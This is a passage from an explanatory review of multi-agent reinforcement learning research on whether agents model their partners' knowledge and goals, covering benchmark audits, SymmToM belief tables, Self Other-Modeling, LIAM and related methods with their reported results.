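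Picking the best policy is acceptable only if it is done for every method. In the Atari comparison, one algorithm appeared better than another because its developers had reported its maximum score during training instead of its final score.

The choice of maps can also change the result. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed published data from 14 StarCraft maps and found that QMIX clearly beat VDN, a simpler algorithm. But the two performed equally well on a plausible selection of six of those maps.

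### An audit of common benchmarks

These precautions are of little use if the task doesn't require agents to keep track of anything. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) checked 37 scenarios from seven popular sets for this requirement. They trained reactive and recurrent networks with both IPPO and MAPPO, a similar method whose critic sees information from all the agents during training. Each combination had ten training runs, and no agents shared weights, so the IPPO agents were strictly independent learners.

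Only the two Overcooked sets take place on a small grid. Overcooked is a cooperative cooking game in which agents fetch ingredients and deliver meals. In V1 every agent sees the whole kitchen, while V2 hides some information from teammates by design. The other sets are:

- MPE, in which agents move around an open plane.
- SMAX V1 and V2, which recreate StarCraft battles.
- MaBrax, in which each agent controls part of a robot's body.
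- Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own.

Tessera and colleagues measured whether memory helped by subtracting the return of reactive agents from that of recurrent agents in a matched run. They called this difference the memory–reactive gap and counted memory as useful only if the gap was reliably above zero across the runs.

They also measured what the agents' actions depended on. Each measure is a conditional mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, once a third is known. Tessera and colleagues scaled it so that 0 means no reduction and 1 means no uncertainty remains. Suppose red's current view leaves it equally likely to go left or right, but its memory of which gem yellow took always settles the matter. Red's memory then scores 1. The four main measures are:

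- History–action relevance: how much an agent's memory helps to predict its action, beyond what it sees now.
- Private information flow: how much a teammate's history and current view help to predict an agent's action, beyond the agent's own history and view.
- Action–action coupling: how closely two agents' actions at the same step go together, beyond what their current views explain. A fixed habit such as "you go left, I go right" can produce it.
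- Directed action information: how much a teammate's past helps to predict an agent's next action, beyond the agent's own past.

Estimates of these quantities can be above zero by chance, so Tessera and colleagues shuffled the order of each agent's actions within every episode and recalculated the measures. They counted a result only if it exceeded the average for the shuffled data. The table shows how many scenarios passed each test.

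| Benchmark | Memory raised returns | Teammate information helped predict actions | Same-step coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX V1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX V2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
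| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 (43.2%) | 26 of 37 (70.3%) | 24 of 37 (64.9%) | 30 of 37 (81.1%) |

History–action relevance, a measure of how closely the agents' actions relate to their history, was above the shuffled level in all 37 scenarios, but memory increased reward in fewer than half of them.

The Overcooked results are the most relevant to grid worlds. Memory did not reliably help in any of the 16 kitchens, and in one V1 kitchen the reactive agents outscored those with memory by a median of 220 points. Teammate information, however, helped predict actions in 20% of V1 kitchens and 82% of V2 kitchens. Tessera and colleagues take the higher V2 figure as a sign that the measure works, because V2's designers set out to hide information from teammates.

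The overall figure of 70.3% is harder to interpret. An agent acting alone chooses from its own history and current view. If both are fully known, information from a teammate cannot help predict the agent's next action, so the true value of private information flow should be zero. Any positive value must come from an incomplete record of the agent's history or from estimation error. Tessera and colleagues used the network's memory state or a short window of recent steps as the record, and they say that their estimators are biased in small samples.

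The test was also lenient. A result can exceed an average by chance about half the time, and a scenario counted if just one agent under one training method passed. The jump between the two Overcooked versions suggests that the measure detects more than noise, but it doesn't show that agents were modelling their teammates.

Tessera and colleagues caution that the measures describe the policies that IPPO and MAPPO learned, not the tasks themselves, so stronger or weaker algorithms could give different results. In Hanabi, they attribute the missing benefit to the algorithms' failure to use memory well. The same could be true of Overcooked V2, where an explicit partner model might find information that the recurrent agents missed. An oracle agent would help to determine whether such information exists.

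MPE was the only set in which every scenario passed every test. Like the grid task of McDonald and colleagues, MPE's Simple Spread task requires agents to cover different landmarks without communicating. Simple Spread had the highest history–action relevance and private information flow of the three MPE tasks.

### Predicting partners without seeing them

Agents can even score well at predicting each other while knowing nothing about what the others are doing. In an earlier paper, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) trained four IPPO agents with separate weights on a task they call the Prediction Game. At each step, an agent sees its two neighbours' previous actions, chooses an action and predicts what each of the other agents will do. The team's reward is the accuracy of the predictions.

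Recurrent agents scored 9.97 on average over ten runs, and reactive agents 9.59. Tessera and colleagues then trained "blind" agents that received no observations, not even of their own past actions, and these still scored about 9. The agents had settled into fixed patterns of action, which made them easy to predict without observing them.

When fixed-policy agents replaced two of the four learners, scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8, and the agents that could see did little better than the blind ones. The learners had adapted to particular partners but had not learned to predict partners in general. High prediction accuracy, like a high return, may therefore mean only that the partners have become predictable.

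Tessera and colleagues also trained new agents with two fixed partners from the start. Each partner repeated a cycle of actions but began every episode at a random point in it, so a learner had to watch the partner to work out its place in the cycle. Recurrent agents now learned to predict their partners well, reactive agents did worse, and blind agents failed, which shows that the networks could use memory to follow a partner when the task required it. A blind agent is also an easy and useful addition to the usual controls, because a task it can solve is a poor test of partner modelling.

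### Correct beliefs and wrong actions

An agent may also hold a correct belief about its partner but fail to act on it. Recent evidence of this comes from language models, which, unlike grid agents, did not learn these tasks by reinforcement, so it is only indirect evidence about independent learners.

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on tasks in a simulated household, where agents have private information and can send few messages. On the hard tasks, the models correctly answered 45.0% of questions about what other agents knew, but succeeded in only 3% to 8% of attempts. No model completed any hard task in all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination, such as an agent telling its partner a crucial fact too late.

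The researchers first checked that agents could complete each task when everyone knew all the private information, which works like an oracle control. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were physically impossible. The size of the gap partly reflects how they built the test, because they developed the hard tasks mostly from examples that current models had failed. On the standard tasks, the gap was reversed: the two best models completed about 40% of attempts but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly.

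In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) tested models that process images and text in a task with two agents. One agent knows which of two boxes contains a reward and has to guide or mislead the other through movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. Telling the first agent to take the other's beliefs into account did not reliably change its behaviour in the expected way. Most models gave no clear signals about the box, and when one did, the other agent usually failed to follow them. The study covered only open models with up to 15 billion parameters, in a single scenario and without a human comparison.

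A hybrid system with a hand-built component that links beliefs to actions succeeded in every condition. It differed from the other models in more than that component, so the comparison does not isolate the component's effect.

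## Giving the policy an estimate of what other agents know

The most direct way to let an agent act on beliefs about its partners is to estimate what each partner knows, update that estimate at every step, and give it to the policy along with the agent's own observation. The general idea dates back to at least 2006, when Makino and Aihara combined reinforcement learning with beliefs about other agents in *Multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithm to handle beliefs of other agents policies*.

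The most detailed grid-world test comes from Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022), in *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*. They distinguish agents by what the policy takes as input:

- A reactive agent uses π(a | oᵢ), where oᵢ is its current observation.
- A zeroth-order agent uses π(a | oᵢ, hᵢ), where hᵢ is its memory of what it knows.
- A theory-of-mind agent uses π(a | oᵢ, hᵢ, ĥᵢⱼ), where ĥᵢⱼ is its estimate of what partner j knows, with one such estimate for each partner.

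### Trading information on a grid

In the SymmToM environment, each agent starts with a few pieces of information and tries to collect the rest. On every turn, an agent moves one cell or stays put, and says one piece that it knows. Only agents in the eight surrounding cells hear it. Agents can see the whole grid, however, so an agent may see two distant agents meet without knowing what they told each other.

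An agent earns one unit of reward for each new piece it hears, and one for each listener to whom its message is new. It also has a recharge base, a cell that pays a large bonus, (n − 1)c for n agents and c pieces, if the agent steps on it after collecting every piece. The agent then forgets everything it learned from others and has to start again. Without the bases, all the agents could gather in one spot, exchange everything and have nothing left to do.

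Sclar and colleagues designed SymmToM around four requirements for a task in which every agent needs theory of mind:

- All agents have the same actions available to them.
- No agent observes the full state.
- Every agent observes at least something about the others.
- Gathering information pays, and the best policy is different from any policy that considers only the agent's own knowledge.

The laser grid does not meet the second requirement, because its agents see everything. In SymmToM, unlike the usual cooperative setting, each agent maximises its own reward. Agents still have a reason to cooperate, because a useful message earns a reward for both the speaker and the listener. But they have no shared goal to complete, so results are given as rewards rather than completion rates or step counts.

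### One update by hand

A SymmToM agent with a partner model keeps a table K with a row for each piece and a column for each agent, including itself. Kᵢⱼ is 1 if the agent believes that agent j knows piece i. The update on each turn is

Kᵢⱼ ← (Fᵢⱼ or Sᵢⱼ or Kᵢⱼ) and not (Bⱼ and Eⱼ)

F marks the pieces each agent started with, which are public in these experiments, and S marks what each agent heard this turn. Bⱼ is 1 if agent j is on its base, and Eⱼ is 1 if column j is full, which means the base will work. (As printed, the rule also clears agent j's starting pieces when it recharges, but F restores them a turn later.)

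The agent fills in S by reasoning about three kinds of message. When it speaks, everyone near it hears the message. When it hears a partner speak, everyone near that partner hears the message too. It has to guess about conversations out of earshot.

Take a constructed example with red, green and blue side by side in a row. Green can hear both of the others, but red and blue cannot hear each other. Red starts with piece 1, green with piece 2 and blue with piece 3, and each says its own piece. Red updates its table as follows:

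| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece 1 | 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 |
| Piece 2 | 0 → 1 | 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Piece 3 | 0 | ? | 1 |

Red said piece 1 next to green, so green knows it. Red heard green say piece 2, and blue was close enough to hear it as well. Red did not hear what blue told green, and Sclar and colleagues tried three ways of filling that gap:

- The conservative version assumes nothing and enters 0.
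- The greedy version assumes that the speaker said whatever the fewest agents around it knew. Blue has only piece 3 to offer, so red enters 1, which is correct.
- The learned version uses a small neural network to estimate the probability that each speaker said each piece. If two speakers near green each had a 50% chance of saying piece 3, green would have heard it with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%.

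One wrong entry can cause others. Green now has all three pieces and can recharge, after which it will know only piece 2. With the greedy version, red sees green step on its base and clears green's column, so red can earn a reward by telling green piece 1 again. With the conservative version, red thinks green never had piece 3 and so could not have recharged, and it keeps believing that green knows piece 1. The greedy version also makes mistakes when a partner holds several pieces and doesn't choose the most useful one, which happens often early in training.

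### Rewards with and without the table

Sclar and colleagues trained teams of three or four agents on 6-by-6 and 12-by-12 grids, with one, two or three pieces per agent. They did nine training runs of 60,000 episodes in each of the 12 settings. An episode lasted 30 turns on the small grid and 60 on the large one. All the agents learned by MADDPG, a centralised training method.

The comparison included a reactive agent, a plain recurrent agent and an oracle agent that received everyone's true knowledge. It also included a hand-written heuristic. Heuristic agents walk to the centre, recite the pieces they know in rotation until they have them all, recharge, and come back. The table gives the average reward per agent, with each figure averaged over four settings:

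| Agent | One piece per agent | Two pieces | Three pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 33 | 22 | 13 |
| Plain recurrent | 36 | 20 | 18 |
| Conservative table | 39 | 34 | 22 |
| Greedy table | 39 | 36 | 23 |
| Learned table | 35 | 21 | 14 |
| Oracle | 56 | 42 | 37 |
| Hand-written heuristic | 49 | 68 | 76 |

Sclar and colleagues summarise such results by averaging the percentage gains across the 12 settings. By this measure, the oracle scored 127% above the reactive agent, and the best version of the table scored 42% above the plain recurrent agent. They also report a gain of about 60% from recurrence, but their published scores give that figure only if the best agent with any kind of memory is used in each setting, and that agent usually has a table. The plain recurrent agent's average gain over the reactive agent is about 17%.

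The 42% is also somewhat inflated, because it uses the best of three versions in each setting. The greedy version earned 39% more than the plain recurrent agent and the conservative version 34% more, while the learned version earned 6% less. Most of the benefit therefore came from recording exchanges that the agent had taken part in or overheard, and guessing about the rest added little. One setting, with three agents and six pieces on the large grid, also raises the average. Greedy agents earned 61 there and plain recurrent agents 24. Without that setting, the greedy version's gain falls to about 28%.

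The heuristic's results fit least well with the view that agents needed to model each other here. It tracks only the agent's own knowledge, yet it beat the oracle in all eight settings with more pieces than agents, by 92% on average. The oracle agents knew exactly what everyone knew but had not learned to meet in the middle and talk. With six pieces on the large grid, they earned less than the greedy agents (40 against 61), which had worse information. The oracle is therefore a poor guide to how much a perfect partner model could add. On many of these maps, the agents seem to have struggled mainly with learning where to go and what to say.

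Using each run's best checkpoint also overstates how well the trained agents perform. Sclar and colleagues chose it because performance sometimes collapsed late in training. They did this for every learned method, so it doesn't obviously favour the table, but it hides how often each method collapsed.

### Tests of particular beliefs

Reward measures belief only indirectly, so Sclar and colleagues also put one trained agent into scenes in which they froze its partners or controlled their movements. The right move depended on what the agent remembered or inferred. These are the average success rates over nine runs:

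| Test | Reactive | Recurrent | Conservative | Greedy | Learned | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember a piece it has heard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Infer what two partners said out of earshot | 0% | 6% | 0% | 25% | 8% | 0% |
| Anticipate whom a partner will seek out | 74% | 74% | 69% | 75% | 69% | 76% |
| Pass on a missing piece without knowing which it is | 43% | 70% | 47% | 29% | 45% | 71% |

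The memory and inference tests took place on the small grid. On the large one, every agent scored zero on both.

Agents did well on the anticipation test, which Sclar and colleagues present as a test of second-order theory of mind. But reactive agents, which have no memory or partner model, did about as well as the rest, so passing the test isn't evidence of reasoning about beliefs. Untrained agents scored at most 33%, which suggests that agents learned a useful habit of movement in training. When the test was to pass on a missing piece, the plain recurrent agents nearly matched the oracle, and all three kinds of agent with a table did much worse.

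The failures are also hard to interpret. In the memory test, the oracle agents always walked to the wrong partner, who would still have given them some reward. Frozen partners may also confuse an agent that has learned that a partner standing still has nothing to offer. Results varied widely between runs of the same method. One run with the learned table passed the memory test every time on the small grid, although the average was 23%.

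### How much of the gain is bookkeeping

The table K includes a column for the agent itself. A reactive agent has no record of the pieces it has picked up, and a plain recurrent agent has to learn, from reward alone, to remember them. Adding K therefore gives the agent a perfect record of the pieces it has picked up, as well as a model of its partners.

Two of the study's measures help to separate the effect on an agent's grasp of its own knowledge from the effect on its grasp of what its partners know. The first is how often an agent steps on its base before it has every piece, which depends on its own knowledge. Plain recurrent agents did this 41% more often than the oracle, while agents with the conservative or greedy table did it about as often as the oracle. The second is how many redundant messages an agent sends, which depends on what its partners know. A message counts as redundant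 if every listener already knew the piece and the speaker had another that would have been new to someone. Plain recurrent agents sent 64% more of these than the oracle, while the conservative and greedy agents sent close to the same number as the oracle. K therefore seems to have helped with both kinds of knowledge.

However, agents that sent fewer redundant messages did not always earn more reward. With three agents and nine pieces on the large grid, greedy agents sent about 10 redundant messages per episode and plain recurrent agents sent 38, yet the greedy agents earned less (14 against 20). The greedy agents may have sent fewer because they met less often, since an agent with nobody nearby cannot send a redundant message. The conservative and greedy agents also tried to say pieces they didn't have, which has the same effect as staying silent, about 50% more often than the oracle. Pointless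 moves differed by less than 15% on average.

A cleaner test would compare agents given only their own column of K with agents given the whole table. Sclar and colleagues did not include such an agent. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) reports this kind of control, but for language-model agents that decide what information to share. One version of GPT-4o kept structured notes on what others believed, while another kept notes on its own plans, with the same form, length and update frequency. The score for managing information was 0.275 with a prompt to reason step by step about privacy, 0.329 with notes about oneself and 0.402 with notes about others. Of the total gain over the reasoning prompt, about 43% came from keeping notes at all and 57% from making them about other agents. These proportions need not hold for grid agents, but a comparison without this control could attribute much of the benefit of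 keeping notes to theory of mind.

K counts as a partner model in a fairly strict sense, since it represents each partner's knowledge separately from the agent's own. But Sclar and colleagues wrote the rules for updating it, so the agents learned to use a record of who knows what without learning that hearing something leads to knowing it. In the neural-network version, where part of the update had to be learned, the benefit disappeared.

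### Filling the gaps from a shared plan

An agent can also estimate what it can't see by assuming its partners follow a known plan. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Epistemic Priors* (Walker, Ide and colleagues) gives every agent an identical deterministic planner. All agents know everyone's starting position and goal, so each one computes the same joint plan without communicating. When an agent can't see a teammate, it fills in the position the plan predicts.

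Walker and colleagues tested this in Simple Spread, on an open plane rather than a grid, with agents trained centrally by QMIX. They compared agents that saw nobody, only nearby teammates, or everyone, and also tested the first two groups with the planned positions added. With those positions, even agents that saw nobody earned about as much reward as agents that saw everyone, and clearly more than agents without them.

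However, the agents estimate only a teammate's position, and the estimate is accurate only while the teammate follows the plan. They computed it once per episode and did not revise it after seeing what the teammate did. Independent learners that are still changing their behaviour would constantly depart from the plan. The planner also already contains a solution to the task, and the experiment does not include a comparison with agents that simply follow it. Some of the apparent benefit of modelling teammates may therefore come from being given a good plan.

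### Estimating a partner's skill

*Improving Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning via Skill Modeling* (Kwiatkowski, 2020) is one of the few studies to report steps. Two agents on a 7-by-7 grid have to visit several subgoals and then a final goal. The partner is either an expert, which is a copy of the trained agent, or a novice, which is an untrained network that moves more or less at random. One variant has two final goals, and which one gives the larger reward depends on whether the partner is an expert or a novice.

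The baseline is a recurrent network trained by PPO. The skill model adds a component that learns to estimate the partner's skill and passes the estimate to the policy. A third agent receives the true skill level, which makes it an oracle. The table shows the average number of steps per episode, with the planner's optimum for comparison:

| Task and partner | Baseline | Skill model | True skill given | Planner |
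|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two final goals, novice | 15.25 | 13.37 | 13.04 | 12.52 |
| Two final goals, expert | 9.92 | 9.82 | 9.38 | 6.14 |
| One final goal, novice | 12.96 | 13.09 | 12.90 | 12.45 |
| One final goal, expert | 9.37 | 8.90 | 9.20 | 6.13 |

With two final goals and a novice partner, the skill model saved nearly two steps, most of the saving from using the true skill level. The share of correct goal choices was 88% with or without the model. With an expert partner, the model hardly made the agents faster, but it raised the share of correct choices from 89% to 94%. Using the true skill level raised it to 99%.

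In the ordinary task with one final goal, even giving an agent its partner's true skill level made little difference. Trained pairs took about 9 steps, while two perfectly coordinated agents would need only about 6. But knowing that a partner is competent doesn't tell an agent which subgoal that partner is about to visit. Agents with the skill model were slightly faster than agents given the true skill level (8.90 steps against 9.20). This can't be due to better information about skill, and probably reflects differences between training runs, which Kwiatkowski's error margins don't include because they only cover variation across test episodes.

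A third variant ended with both agents choosing whether to cooperate. The skill model helped when partners were either experts or novices, but showed no clear benefit when their skill ranged between the two.

A reactive agent also did surprisingly well in the task with two final goals, choosing correctly about 80% of the time. Kwiatkowski watched the episodes and saw that two trained agents stayed close together and walked to the experts' goal, while an agent far from its partner headed for the novices' goal. The distance between them had become a visible signal of skill, so the agents didn't need to remember what their partner had done. Partners from a separate training run might not give the same signal.

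### Beliefs about the world or about a partner

*Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Pritz and Leung, 2025) provides the closest comparison using decentralised learners on grids. Each agent first learns to infer the full state from its own history, using recorded episodes of random play labelled with the true state. It then learns a policy from its own observations, the inferred state and the uncertainty of that inference. The policy is trained with I2Q, a variant of Q-learning that learns values as though partners will act optimally. Pritz and Leung compared this method with recurrent versions of I2Q and hysteretic Q-learning, both without the separately trained belief.

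The belief raised final returns in three of the four tasks: visiting an information point to find out which of three treasures is real, gathering scattered treasures, and collecting keys to open an exit. Agents with the belief also learned faster in the treasure-finding and key-collecting tasks, but more slowly in the gathering task. Pritz and Leung report returns from three training runs, but not completion rates or step counts. The agents with the belief also had recorded states to learn from that the baselines did not.

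These beliefs are about the world. Both agents receive the same observation in the treasure-finding task and pool what they see in the gathering task, so neither has private knowledge for the other to infer.

The fourth task does require agents to infer what their partners know, and the method failed on it. Ten agents start in the middle of a hexagonal grid with six reward fields, two of which pay more. Only two agents know which ones, so the other eight have to work it out from how those two move. Pritz and Leung explain that agents that move at random don't reveal what they know, so the belief model had nothing to learn from.

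An observer learns more from watching an informed agent if that agent reliably goes to rich fields. Each field starts with a one-in-three chance of being rich. By Bayes' rule, watching an informed agent that picks its field at random leaves that chance unchanged, but if the agent goes to a rich field 90% of the time, the field it heads for has a 90% chance of being rich. The informed agents could become this predictable only by learning, and the belief model's training had ended by then. The recurrent baselines kept learning throughout and also did badly, so more training data alone might not have solved the problem.

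### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare completion rates and steps for independent Q-learners or IPPO agents trained on the same small grid with and without an estimate of their partners' beliefs. In the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, Mirsky, Taylor and Yeoh propose a similar setup, in which a follower tries to bring food or water to a leader on a grid who is either hungry or thirsty. The follower would infer the leader's goal, rather than its beliefs, from the leader's movements and use that goal as an input to its policy. The three researchers expect this to speed up learning considerably but report no results.

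*Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems* (Yuan, Fu and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in two games, agents with theory of mind outperformed all earlier decentralised-execution methods that lacked it. However, training may have been centralised.

Accurate information about a partner can also make independent learners cooperate less. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents learned separately to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Agents trained against a mixture of fixed and learning opponents came to cooperate, but those told which opponent they faced ended up defecting. The players' interests conflict in this game, so the result is only weak evidence about teams with a shared reward.

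Belief inputs also increase the number of situations that a Q-learner must cover if it stores its values in a table. Three agents can occupy a 6-by-6 grid in 42,840 ways if no two share a cell. With three pieces of information, the table K has six entries that can change, which multiplies the number of situations by 64, to about 2.7 million. A SymmToM run on that grid gives each agent 1.8 million turns, fewer than one per situation, and each situation has 15 possible actions. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports a related problem on the larger of its two grids, where the winning method depended on how the program broke ties between equally valued actions, even after training. The study recommends matching the tie-breaking rule across methods, measuring how much of the state space each learner has visited, and testing trained and random agents against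 the same random opponents. Without such checks, it would be unclear whether a Q-learner that did worse with belief inputs had simply had too little practice with them.

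## Learning to predict a partner's goals and actions

Agents can also learn a partner model from examples, without hand-written rules like those in SymmToM. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) gave an early demonstration on grids with a neural network called ToMnet. One part of ToMnet condenses an agent's past episodes into a description of what is typical of that agent, and another condenses the current episode so far into a description of its present mental state. A third part uses both descriptions to predict the agent's next move and which objects it will take.

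ToMnet, a neural network, learned to infer agents' goals from their movements, and it passed a grid version of the false-belief test. It saw the whole grid and every move but never acted, and each agent it predicted was alone on its grid. These results show that a network can learn a model of another agent, but not that the model would help a team coordinate.

### Training a predictor beside the policy

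An agent that has to act needs a policy as well as a predictor, and most methods train the two together. The usual objective is a weighted sum:

L = L_task + λ L_pred

L_task is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, L_pred is an auxiliary loss for wrong predictions, and λ sets how much L_pred counts. When the model predicts a partner's next action, L_pred is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the action the partner took. With five possible actions, an untrained model gives each a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.61. If training raises the correct action's probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. L_pred changes the network's weights but not the agent's reward, whereas some other methods use prediction error as a reward.

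Training adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so it matters which weights each term can reach. There are three common arrangements:

- Shared network: the predictor is an extra output of the policy network, and both losses change the layers they share. The policy benefits if features that help to predict the partner also help to choose actions.
- Separate encoder: the prediction loss trains a second network, whose output becomes an input to the policy. If the task loss can't reach the encoder, nothing tells the encoder which facts about the partner matter for the task.
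- Adjustable goal: the task loss alone trains the weights, and the prediction loss changes only the agent's current estimate of its partner's goal.

The predictor also needs correct answers to learn from. On a grid, an agent can often work out a visible partner's action from the partner's change of position, but it may not be able to tell whether a partner that didn't move chose to stay put or walked into a wall. A partner's observations and network activations are private, so any method that uses them as training targets needs centralised training.

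### Which goal would explain that move?

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues tested the adjustable-goal arrangement in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Self Other-Modeling, uses the agent's own policy as its model of the partner. The policy network takes in the grid, the agent's goal and an estimate of the partner's goal. At each step:

1. The agent sees its partner move.
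2. It runs its own network from the partner's position with the two goals swapped, which gives the probability of each move if the partner had the estimated goal.
3. It adjusts the estimate in ten small steps to make the observed move more probable, leaving the network's weights alone.
4. It gives the most likely goal to its policy and chooses its own move.

Suppose an agent knows that, in its partner's position, it would step left with probability 0.7 if it wanted orange coins, 0.2 if it wanted cyan and 0.1 if it wanted red. When the partner steps left, the agent's estimate of the partner's goal shifts towards orange. If the three colours were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule would put orange at 70% after one such move and 91% after two. Self Other-Modeling shifts the estimate in the same direction without this calculation, and evidence builds up because each adjustment starts from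 the previous estimate.

The method assumes that the partner would act as the agent would. In step 2, the agent also supplies its own true goal to the simulated partner, though the real partner may not have worked out that goal yet. The agent therefore models the partner's goal but not its beliefs.

Each agent has its own weights and learns from its own reward, so the setup is close to independent learning, although the agents see the whole grid and every move. Raileanu and colleagues compared these agents with an oracle that knew the partner's goal, an agent with no partner model, and two agents that predicted the partner's next action, one with a shared network and one with a separate predictor. They trained each method five times on three games.

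In the coin game, played on an 8-by-8 grid, the team's reward is the sum of the squared numbers of coins collected in the two agents' colours, minus the squared number collected in a third colour. Self Other-Modeling earned more than every agent except the oracle. Its estimate of the partner's goal became and stayed correct in about 75% of episodes. The two action predictors were right about half the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, but like the agent with no model, they collected as many coins of the penalised colour as of their partner's colour. Many of a partner's steps may be easy to predict without showing which colour it wants.

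In the competitive recipe game, two agents on a 4-by-6 grid need some of the same items, and there are only enough for one to finish. Self Other-Modeling won 75% to 80% of games against the agents without a goal estimate, which won 15% to 20%, but it lost to the oracle by a wide margin.

The door game comes closest to testing shared goal completion. Two agents on a 5-by-9 grid succeed if either reaches its goal, but every goal is behind a door that stays open only while the other agent stands on the matching switch, so the agent at the switch must work out which goal its partner wants. Self Other-Modeling had a higher average completion rate than either the agent with no model or the two action predictors, though its lead over the predictors was smaller than in the other games. It took longer to infer the goal here, and an agent can use its own policy to interpret its partner only after learning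 both roles.

*MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) builds on a similar idea. Its agents learn to infer their own goals and beliefs from their own actions, then apply what they have learned to other agents' actions. With limited training, their win rate was 54% higher than that of earlier decentralised methods that also learn to simulate their environment. But the tests were StarCraft battles, which are very different from small grids, and the agents also use their inferences to plan ahead.

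### Reconstructing what the partner sees

Self Other-Modeling needs to see its partner's moves at all times. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted an agent that could manage without this once trained. Their method, Local Information Agent Modelling or LIAM, uses a separate encoder. This is a recurrent network that compresses the agent's own observations and past actions into a short list of numbers, z. A second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the partner's current observation and action from z. Over an episode of H steps, the prediction loss is

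L_pred = (1/H) Σ [ (ôₜ − oₜ)² − log p(aₜ) ]

where oₜ and aₜ are the partner's true observation and action, ôₜ is the reconstructed observation, and p(aₜ) is the probability the decoder gave to the true action. The policy receives the agent's observation and z, but the task loss does not change the encoder. After training, the agent discards the decoder and needs only its own history.

In one of the three test tasks, two agents must each go to a landmark of their own colour, but each can see only its partner's colour. The learner sent different messages, watched how its partner reacted, and used the encoder to identify its own colour with over 90% accuracy after ten steps. In one episode it first inferred the wrong colour and headed for the wrong landmark, then corrected itself.

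The grid task was level-based foraging, in which two agents on a 20-by-20 grid collect four pieces of food. Some pieces can be collected only when both agents are next to them. The learner sees only four cells in each direction. On this task and the other two, LIAM's returns were closer to those of an agent given the partner's actual observations and actions than to those of a recurrent agent with no explicit model of its partner.

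Some of LIAM's advantage in the foraging task may come from better information about the map rather than from modelling the partner. The partner sees the entire grid, so an encoder trained to reconstruct the partner's observation also learns to infer where the hidden food is. In the colour task, Papoudakis and colleagues trained a version that reconstructed the agent's own action and next observation instead of the partner's. It earned the lowest returns of the seven versions they compared, so an extra prediction task was not enough by itself to produce the gain there.

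LIAM is further from independent learning than Self Other-Modeling because its training requires the partner's private observations and only one agent learns. Each partner follows one of ten fixed policies, so the model is never trained on a partner whose policy is changing.

### When the partner is learning too

A predictor trained on past behaviour lags behind a partner that is still learning. Suppose the partner at the doorway waits 90% of the time at first, and this rate falls steadily to 20% over 1,000 episodes. A predictor fitted to the last 500 episodes estimates roughly the average rate over that period, which was the partner's true rate 250 episodes ago, so its estimate is 17.5 percentage points too high. When the partner waits only 40% of the time, the predictor still estimates 57.5% and wrongly treats waiting as the more likely action. This error lasts for 250 episodes.

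Using only the most recent episodes would shorten the lag but make the estimate noisier. A predictor that also learned how fast the partner was changing could correct for the lag instead. *Learning to Model Opponent Learning* (Davies, Tian and Wang, 2020) does this with a method called LeMOL. One recurrent network summarises each finished episode, and another uses the summaries to update a description of the opponent as it learns. The predictor combines this description with what has happened so far in the current episode.

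LeMOL was tested in Keep-Away, a game in which a defender tries to keep an attacker away from a goal, played on an open plane rather than a grid. The attacker learned by MADDPG, a centralised method. Over 15 runs, tracking the attacker's learning made predictions more accurate and stable, and the defender performed better. The benefit was greater when the predictor was more accurate. In the decentralised version, the defender could not use the attacker's observations or policy in training, but it performed nearly as well as a defender trained by MADDPG. With an untrained predictor, the decentralised defender was unstable and performed badly.

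The comparison with the untrained predictor is good evidence that prediction accuracy mattered here, because the network was otherwise the same. But LeMOL learns how opponents change from several complete training histories, each about 61,000 episodes long. This extra experience should count toward the training total, and it helps only if the next opponent learns in a similar way. The defender also sees every action the attacker takes.

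In a team, the partner's learning depends partly on what the agent does. The LOLA method accounts for this by estimating how the agent's updates will change its partner's updates. Davies and colleagues point out that LOLA's success depends on training two agents of the same kind together.

### Accurate predictors that earn less

Better prediction doesn't always come with better performance. *TransAM* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) compared several agent models on four tasks, including level-based foraging and a small Overcooked kitchen. As with LIAM, one agent learned while the others followed fixed policies. PEL and CAIL were generally better than LIAM at predicting other agents' actions but earned considerably lower returns overall. CAIL earned good returns on the two cooperative tasks, where its predictions were relatively poor, and low returns on the other two, where its predictions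 were better.

TransAM, the new method, replaces LIAM's recurrent encoder with a transformer, a network that can draw directly on any recent step. Wallace and colleagues varied its design on a task in which three agents have to cover three landmarks. Returns are negative, so higher means closer to zero:

| Version of TransAM | Return | Accuracy of action predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | −48.76 | 85.72% |
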